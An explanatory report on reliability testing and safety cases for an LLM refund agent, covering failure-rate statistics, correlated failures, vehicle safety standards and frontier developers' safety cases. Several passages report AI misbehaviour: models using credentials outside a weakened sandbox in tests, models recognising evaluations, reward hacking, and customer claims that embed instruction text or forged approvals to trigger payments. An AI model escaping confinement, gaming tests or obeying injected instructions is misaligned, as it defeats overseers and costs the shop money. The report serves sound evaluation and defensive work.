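In statistical model checking, a program draws simulation runs at random, checks each trace against a formula from the section on requirements, and stops when it has enough evidence. Suppose engineers want to tell a good system, which fails in 0.1% of runs, from a bad one, which fails in 1%, with at most about a 5% chance of error either way. A clean run is 0.999/0.99 times as likely with the good system, and a failure is ten times as likely with the bad one. The program combines these factors into a running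 likelihood ratio and stops when it reaches 19 to 1 in either direction. It accepts the system after about 325 clean runs, requires about 255 more runs for each failure, and rejects the system if two failures occur within roughly the first 180 runs. A bad system therefore usually fails the test early. The method needs a formula that can judge each run and a realistic way to draw the runs.

In scenario weighting, engineers measure the failure rate separately for each type of situation and combine the results according to how often each type occurs. Waymo does this for human drivers by adjusting their crash rate to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day because the available mileage data are annual averages.

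All three methods require a known distribution of conditions. Nobody knows the probability of every customer message, but the shop does know how often each type of claim arrives. Suppose it tests 1,000 conversations of each of three types:

| Type of claim | Share of claims | Failures in 1,000 runs | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €100 | 90% | 0 | 0% |
| Above €100 | 9% | 5 | 0.045% |
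| Contains text that resembles an instruction | 1% | 40 | 0.04% |

The estimated overall failure rate is 0.085%, and nearly half of it comes from 1% of the claims. If claims of that kind rise to 5% of the total, the overall rate roughly triples.

Importance sampling also works for faults in the agent's tools, because the shop can measure from its logs how often these occur. If one payment confirmation in 500 arrives late, a tester can delay the confirmation in every run. If the agent then pays twice in 20 of 500 runs, the real rate is about 0.04 × 1/500, or 1 in 12,500 payments. A tester would need about 250,000 payments in ordinary traffic to see 20 double payments.

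### Success many times in a row

A customer-service agent has to get the same kind of task right repeatedly. If each run succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, eight runs all succeed with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gives the general formula pᵏ for k runs, where p is the probability that a single run succeeds.

The formula applies to one task, and averages over many tasks can mislead. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a 43% chance of completing a given task in all eight of eight runs. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same 90% average, but it completes 90% of tasks in all eight runs.

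Real agents are somewhere in between. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 language models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, including refunds. A program checked the resulting database records.

| Model | Average success per run | Tasks completed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

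If all tasks were equally hard for Claude Opus 5, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them in every one of the 20 runs. But its failures are concentrated in particular tasks, which a shop could identify and give to its staff. Qwen completed 89% of tasks at least once, but its failures are more widely spread, so few tasks were safe to leave to it. Li and colleagues also found that many failed runs ended normally after valid changes to the database, so a shop can't count failures by counting error messages.

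Even 20 successes in 20 runs of a task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, by the exact version of the rule of three.

Other tests show similar gaps. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when all three attempts at a task had to succeed rather than just one. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on finding the causes of software failures. With a weaker model, Luna, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes over the same cases, while a rival scored between 66% and 71%. A developer who ran each agent once could have concluded that either was better. With a stronger model, Sol, the share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in only some passes fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

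Agents can fail just as consistently. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right in all three attempts.

Yagubyan (2026) examined what changes between runs of the same request in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (an average score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the arguments they passed varied more (0.69). When the sequence of calls was stable, 90% of results were correct, compared with 61% when it wasn't. Variation in the arguments had no clear link to success, and Yagubyan calls it benign. This is doubtful for the refund agent, whose arguments include the refund amount and the order number.

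### Where the randomness comes from

An LLM agent can produce different text from the same request, partly by design. The language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random using those probabilities. Developers can turn off the random draw by always taking the most probable token, but the text may still vary.

Computers round the results of additions, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A supplier's servers process requests from many customers together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one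 the model outputs, and all the text that follows may then differ.

Other variation comes from outside the model. Tool replies contain the current time and changing stock levels, and in tests another language model often plays the customer.

Removing the randomness would make failures easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't make them rarer. It would also make repeating a test pointless, because an agent that always responds the same way to a given complaint would produce the same result in all 300 runs.

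### Why new tasks are worth more than repeated runs

Repeated runs of one complaint are related even when the agent is random, because all of them share whatever makes that complaint easy or hard. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. If a tester runs M tasks N times each, the variance of the average success rate is

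(τ² + s²/N)/M,

where τ² measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks and s² is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. Suppose the average success rate is 70%, with τ² = 0.09 and s² = 0.12.

| Test | Total runs | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, once each | 80 | ±10.0 points |
| 80 tasks, 20 times each | 1,600 | ±6.8 points |
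| 1,600 tasks, once each | 1,600 | ±2.2 points |

The robot experiment *SayDo* had this problem, with 11,480 episodes but only eleven tasks.

The bound from the rule of three also depends on how failures are spread across complaints. Suppose the shop tests 30 complaints ten times each and sees no failures. If failures are equally likely on every complaint, the 300 runs support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If the agent always fails on certain complaints and never on others, the test amounts to 30 runs and only supports a claim that the rate is below 10%. The shop doesn't know in advance which case is closer to the truth, so it should use most of its runs on different complaints.

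Milletarì and Kundu add that no number of runs can correct an unrepresentative set of tasks. A larger sample also can't correct an unrealistic simulation, which was apparently the main cause of OpenAI's 21-fold error on calculator hacking.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes even more runs when failures are rare. Distinguishing a failure rate of 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500 runs of each version, by the formula in the section on automated search, while distinguishing 10% from 20% takes 200. A regression test, which checks whether an update has made the agent worse, can therefore detect a large drop in performance on common tasks but will usually miss a doubling in the rate of a rare failure.

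Running both versions on the same tasks helps because task difficulty then affects both equally. Only the tasks where their results differ give evidence about the update. Suppose the new version fails on 12 tasks that the old one completed, and completes 4 that the old one failed. If the update made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the shop has reason to suspect that the new version is worse, but not enough evidence to be confident. Xu and colleagues use paired comparisons like this and keep all runs of a task together, so that a repeated run never counts as a new task.

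### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tries to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Some requests are much more likely than others to produce a given bad response, and the total risk depends heavily on the worst of them. The method estimates the probability of that response for each request in a sample, measures how the highest probability grows as the sample gets larger, and extends the trend using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

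Suppose the riskiest of 100 complaints has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an unapproved payment, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the riskiest of a million complaints will have a one-in-100 chance, so the shop could anticipate unapproved payments long before seeing one.

The forecast depends on the trend continuing and on the sampled requests resembling future ones. The paper suggests checking how well the statistical model fits each forecast and adding estimates of uncertainty. A shop would need both before relying on a forecast. The method is also harder to apply to an agent, because a tester with access to the model's token probabilities can compute the chance of a particular reply directly, but an unapproved payment may follow many different conversations.

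### Failures that occur together

Engineers often add a second component to catch the failures of the first. For example, an agent might attempt a forbidden payment in 1% of cases, and a checker might miss 1% of forbidden payments. If these failures are independent, a forbidden payment gets through in only one case in 10,000. But the checker adds nothing if it misses every forbidden payment the agent attempts.

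Failures in separately written software turned out to be much less independent than engineers had hoped. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. Each version failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If people working separately make the same mistakes, two copies of one language model are likely to share even more. Using a different model should help, but how much it helps has to be measured.

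To show that the agent and its checker fail together in fewer than one case in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs of the pair without a joint failure. Testing each separately takes fewer runs, but multiplying their failure rates assumes that they fail independently, which is what the tester wanted to establish.

Shared faults also make failures cluster. A shop that handles 200 claims a day with a failure rate of one in 10,000 would expect one failure every 50 days. But if the courier changes the format of its delivery notes and the agent misreads the new format, every claim at every shop that uses the same model may go wrong on the same day.

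### Why a failure rate says little about attacks

The rule of three assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as inputs in real use. A fraudster breaks this assumption by repeating any input that works, as the section on automated search explained.

A fraudster who keeps trying can succeed even if no single attack works reliably. Suppose the shop concludes from 300 clean runs that each attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. If the true rate is just under 1%, a fraudster who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

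The table shows which claims about the refund agent test runs can support.

| Claim | What it takes | When it stops being valid |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary claims leads to a wrong payment | About 3,000 clean runs on different claims drawn at random from recent traffic | The agent or the mix of claims changes |
| The agent handles this one complaint correctly at least 99% of the time | About 300 clean runs of that complaint | The agent, its tools or the wording changes |
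| Fewer than 1% of this collection of attacks succeed | About 300 clean runs on attacks drawn at random from the collection | An attacker writes a new one |
| Fewer than 1% of future attacks will succeed | No number of runs is enough | – |
| Fewer than one payment in a billion is wrong | About 3 billion clean runs | Long before the test ends |

For the last two claims, the shop has to rely on limits on what the agent can do, such as a payment tool that checks approvals itself.

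## Can the evidence be assembled into a safety case, and how long does it last?

A safety case consists of claims about a system, evidence for those claims, and arguments for why the evidence supports them. For the refund agent, the evidence includes a proof about the payment tool, 3,000 clean conversations and 300 failed attacks, none of which alone shows that the agent is fit for use.

The United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The paper also cites a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation. A diagram in this notation has the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and references to evidence at the bottom.

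### Two small safety cases

The main claim for the brake is that the car stops at least 2 m before a stationary obstacle, under stated conditions. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete enough | An STPA, reviewed by a second team | The method checks every control action in four ways |
| The controller brakes in time if the assumptions hold | The braking proof | The proof covers every run of the model |
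| The code and control unit behave like the proved controller | Software- and hardware-in-the-loop tests | The traces match at each stage |
| The assumptions hold on real roads | Measurements on a track | The roads resemble the track |

The last claim is the weakest, because a proof that assumes a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² doesn't apply on ice. The engineers can exclude ice from the stated conditions, but the car then has to detect ice.

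For the refund agent, the main claim is that it rarely pays money the shop doesn't owe.

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment above €100 has its own approval | The proof about the payment tool | The proof allows the language model to propose anything |
| The agent can move money only through that tool | A review of access rights, and a test of every tool that could issue money or store credit | The agent can act only through its tools |
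| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary claims leads to a wrong payment | 3,000 clean runs on recent claims | Next month's claims resemble last month's |
| Fraudsters gain little from payments of up to €100 | 300 attacks from a collection, all unsuccessful | Future attacks resemble the collection |

The last claim is again the weakest, because fraudsters will write new attacks. More testing can't fix that, but the shop can replace the claim with one about losses. Suppose the payment tool also requires approval to pay any one customer more than €100 a month, or all customers together more than €10,000 a day. Fraudsters then can't take more than €10,000 a day through unapproved payments, whatever they write, and a proof can support that claim. If €10,000 is too much, the shop can lower the limit.

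Laying out the claims also shows how doubts add up. If a safety case depends on four claims and a team is 95% sure of each, the team's confidence in the whole case could be as low as 80%.

### Three standards for vehicles

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, requires a safety case. It covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a bug in the code. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (up to 3). A total of 10 gives the strictest safety level, D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Hard braking for no reason on a motorway could score 3 + 4 + 3, which gives level D. Higher levels require stricter design and testing methods.

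This fits the agent's payment tool and workflow code, where a malfunction is a departure from a specification. It fits the language model poorly because the agent can accept a forged approval without any part malfunctioning. The ratings also measure injury to people, so the shop would need its own scale for financial losses.

ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation. A working camera, for example, may miss a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers reduce the risk from triggering conditions they know about, such as the low sun, and search for ones they don't. Many agent failures are of the same kind, such as when an agent misreads a shortened table. However, the standard excludes deliberate attacks, which car makers handle under a separate cybersecurity standard. Its approach would therefore cover a customer's honest but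 misleading note but not a fraudster's forged approval.

UL 4600 is a standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products that operate without human supervision. It requires an independently assessed safety case and lists topics the case has to address, but largely leaves the choice of methods to the developer. It also requires developers to measure, after release, whether the claims still hold. The brake's maker could track how often cars decelerate at less than 5 m/s² in emergency stops, and the shop could track how often staff reverse a payment. UL 4600 is the closest fit of the three because its central requirement, an argument that somebody else can examine, doesn't depend on how the software works. Its lists of topics were written with roads in mind, so agent developers would have to write new ones.

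### An operating domain for the refund agent

Each of these claims holds only within an operating domain, the conditions for which the evidence is valid. For a car, these might be certain roads, speeds and types of weather. The shop could define its agent's operating domain as follows.

| Condition | Inside the domain | How the shop can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Order lookup, email and payment, in named versions | Exactly, in code |
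| Data sources | The order database, approval records and delivery notes | Exactly, in code |
| Users | Customers logged in to the account that placed the order | Exactly, in code |
| Amounts | Up to €100 without approval and €1,000 with it | Exactly, in code |
| Languages | English, French and German | With a language detector, which may misjudge mixed messages |
| Requests | Refunds for lost, damaged or returned goods | With a language model |
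| Content | No text that tries to give the agent instructions | With a language model, unreliably |

Such boundaries are vague even for vehicles. "Light rain" has no natural upper limit. Engineers can set one at 2.5 mm an hour, but most cars can't measure rainfall that precisely, and the same rain affects old and new asphalt differently. A car that copes with rain and low sun each alone may also fail when they occur together.

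The objection is correct about the last three rows of the table. But the boundaries in the first four rows are sharper than almost any boundary for a car, because software can read an amount or a tool's version without error. The agent can also usually pass a claim that falls outside its domain to a person.

Even a vague boundary can reduce risk. In the earlier example, claims with text resembling an instruction were 1% of the total but contributed 0.04 percentage points of the 0.085% failure rate. If a filter sends 80% of these claims to staff, who handle them correctly, the overall rate falls to 0.053%. This assumes that the claims the filter misses are no more dangerous than the ones it catches, which will be false if a fraudster tries different wordings until one gets through.

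### Does a narrow task need a language model?

Once the shop has written down such a domain, it may not need a large language model. Benthall and Clark (2025) argue in *Validity Is What You Need* that strict validation often makes one unnecessary. To validate an agent, its designers have to describe the task, define its objectives and build checks for them. By then, they may know enough to do the job with a small language model, a conventional expert system or a standard optimisation method, which would be cheaper, faster and easier to understand.

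Both authors work for Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, so they have a commercial interest in validation. Their evidence about the weaknesses of language models dates from 2025 or earlier, and much of it no longer describes current models. Their argument doesn't depend on that evidence, though, because a database lookup is easier to validate than even a very good language model.

Ordinary code works well for deciding whether to pay a refund. It can approve one if the order is in the database, the courier has recorded the parcel as lost and the amount is below €100. It works less well for reading a message such as "the blue one came but my sister's didn't". The shop could use a language model to turn that message into an order number and a reason, ask the customer to confirm them, and leave the decision to code. Most of the safety case would then concern the code.

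The argument also fails for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A set of tests can show that a program sorts a list correctly, but something still has to write the program, so a coding agent may need a language model even when its validation is excellent.

### How AI developers use safety cases

Companies that build the most capable models have adopted safety cases for risks far larger than a wrong refund. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, recommended that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases, and consider using them to assess compliance with any future regulation.

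Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of this structure. Its part on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. The third is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Four smaller claims support it, covering experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the training Anthropic actually used, and an assessment of the models' behaviour.

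Anthropic also lists limitations, two of which directly affect these claims. If a model's tendencies can change suddenly with scale, experience with earlier models is weaker evidence about the next one. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, good behaviour in the assessment is also weaker evidence. Writing the argument down makes such connections easy to find, so it is worth doing even when the conclusion remains uncertain.

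OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any of its most advanced models continues reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

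OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November and divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Staff then use the model for real work, with access to the internet and the company's source code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on programs that block dangerous requests. After release, it also investigates misuse.

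Each stage is in effect a new operating domain. Evidence that a model can't escape an isolated computer is of little use for predicting what it will do with the company's source code, so the safety argument has to change when the model's access does. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. An internal advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

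Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety-critical systems at the University of York, argue that the research behind such cases concentrates on whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas a conventional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. A developer that argues mainly from tests that found nothing wrong has no equivalent of those decisions.

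They also found a published template in which evidence supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument in between. The refund agent's case would have the same fault if it went straight from "300 attacks failed" to "the agent resists attacks". A reader would then have no stated assumption to dispute. Feakins and colleagues warn that safety cases written this way can become "paper safety", documents that merely approve a decision somebody has already made.

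OpenAI's guidelines for training address part of the first criticism, which was published six months earlier. Paper safety remains a danger because a company that wants to release a model also writes the case for releasing it. Feakins and colleagues offer their own sample safety case, covering development, deployment and the period afterwards. It is only an illustration, so it doesn't show that such a case would catch problems that the developers' versions miss.

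Outside assessors can help with this conflict of interest. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their independence will depend on the terms. METR (2026) drafted the published summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses this arrangement, but people would question the independence of a car maker's assessor if the car maker could edit the report.

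### Changing a system that has already passed

A safety case describes one version of a system, and both cars and agents change after release. Regulated industries handle this with change-impact analysis. Engineers describe the proposed change and follow recorded links from the changed part to the requirements, proofs and tests that depend on it. They then repeat the affected work and update the safety case before releasing the new version.

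Suppose a new sensor raises the brake's response time from 0.3 s to 0.35 s. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the required distance rises from 33 m to 34 m. The braking proof still holds with the new value of τ, but engineers have to change the controller's threshold and repeat the timing tests on the control unit. They can keep the tyre-grip measurements, because grip doesn't depend on the sensor.

This saves work only if engineers know what depends on what. They know this for the agent's payment tool, but nobody does for the inside of a language model. Adding an instruction to be friendlier to customers, for example, could change how the agent responds to a fourth demand for a refund. So after any change to the model or its instructions, the shop has to assume that any of the model's choices may have changed.

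Medical devices have a procedure for changes that developers can foresee. Ordinarily, a manufacturer in the United States needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain changes in advance. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
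- a protocol for making and testing them, including the results they must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

For example, the maker of software that detects irregular heartbeats might plan to retrain it on data from a new sensor. If the retrained version meets the agreed standard, the maker can release it without a new application. The plan doesn't cover changing the software to detect a different disease. The FDA's guidance on these plans is final, as Mirto and colleagues note, but its broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime is still a draft.

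The shop could use the same idea. Its plan might allow a new version of the model if it produces no wrong payments on 3,000 recent claims, and require a fresh safety case before the agent gets a new tool. But the FDA's procedure assumes that the manufacturer decides when the device changes. Benthall and Clark point out that an outside supplier may update the model, and that its performance can shift in ways that disrupt the applications built on it. So the shop should use a fixed version if the supplier offers one. Much of the shop's evidence will then expire when the supplier withdraws that version.

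### What makes evidence expire

Different events affect different parts of the refund agent's case.

| Event | Evidence that no longer holds | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | All results that depend on the model's choices | The proof about the payment tool, and tests of the workflow code |
| New code in a tool | Proofs and tests of that tool, and conversations that used it | Conversations that never used it |
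| A new description of a tool | Every conversation, because the model reads the description each time | The proof about the payment tool |
| A longer memory | Tests that started with an empty memory | The proof about the payment tool |
| New traffic, such as customers in another country | The overall failure rate | Failure rates for unchanged types of claim |
| A new kind of attack | The claim that future attacks resemble the collection | Limits on what the agent can pay |

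The proof appears so often in the last column because it doesn't depend on any assumption about the model, but it would no longer hold if there were a second route to the payment service.

Test results can change greatly when the model changes. Anthropic tested whether its models would use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Applying the older figure to the newer model would have overstated the rate by a factor of about 13.

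This change was an improvement, but a developer could not have assumed it would be, and switching to an older or cheaper model could reverse it. Some of the fall may also be due to Mythos 5.2's greater awareness of being tested.

The model can even change from one request to the next. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, block a request, an older model answers it. According to Pogorelec, this is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology requests. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, so an update changes both the main model and how often the older models answer. A refund agent will rarely trigger these safeguards, but the safety case for a security agent should cover every model that may respond.

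A conclusion can also expire because people learn something new, even if the system stays the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". The company attributes this to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The shop should likewise reopen its case if another company's agent, built on the same model, pays out on forged approvals.

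Some evidence is already old when it appears. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot of the model, but they came out only on 9 November. By then, METR had published a newer assessment with much more information from inside Anthropic, and it directs readers to that assessment.

Fixed review dates are poorly suited to such rapid change. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews its governance framework at least once every 12 months, and must update it sooner if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise risk. The requirement to update sooner matters more, because Mythos 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, and at that pace five versions would appear between annual reviews.

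### Deciding what to retest

Repeating every test after every change is safe but uses a lot of resources. For ordinary software, a tool can record which code each test runs and repeat only the tests that reach changed code, since the others should give the same results as before.

The shop can do this with traces. Suppose 400 of its 3,000 recorded test conversations use the tool that looks up a payment's status. If a programmer changes only the tool's code, the shop can repeat just those 400. If the programmer also rewrites the tool's description, all 3,000 are affected, because the model receives the description even when it doesn't use the tool. Developers who treat descriptions as documentation could easily miss this.

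When traffic changes, the shop may not need new runs at first, because it can reweight its existing failure rates. It needs new tests only for types of claim it has never measured or whose content has changed.

After changing the model, the shop can first test the new version on the conversations that could do the most harm and those on which the old model failed. This quickly detects a clearly unfit version but is a poor way to find new weaknesses, because different models often fail on different inputs, as the experiment with 200 edited prompts showed. The shop therefore also needs a fresh random sample of claims on which to compare both versions.

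Finally, the shop can give the new version a small share of real claims while the old version handles the rest. This tests the agent on real customers and tools, but it is slow. If the shop receives 200 claims a day and the new version gets 5% of them, it handles ten a day. After a month without a wrong payment, the shop can conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 300 days, and at the recent pace the supplier would have released four more versions by then.
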